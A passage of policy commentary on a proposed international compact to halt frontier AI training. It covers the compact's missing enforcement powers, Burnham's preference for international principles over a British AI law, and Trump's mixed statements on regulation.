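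An international stop would need disclosure and independent checks, among other things, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the announced subjects don't include a power to order a halt or a penalty for ignoring one. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. If the negotiations drag on, the government would be letting a voluntary agreement delay binding rules, as critics say AI companies do.

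The compact will also need American support. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Because the companies closest to the frontier are American, an agreement that the United States didn't join could restrict what they sell abroad, but they would still decide for themselves whether to stop training.
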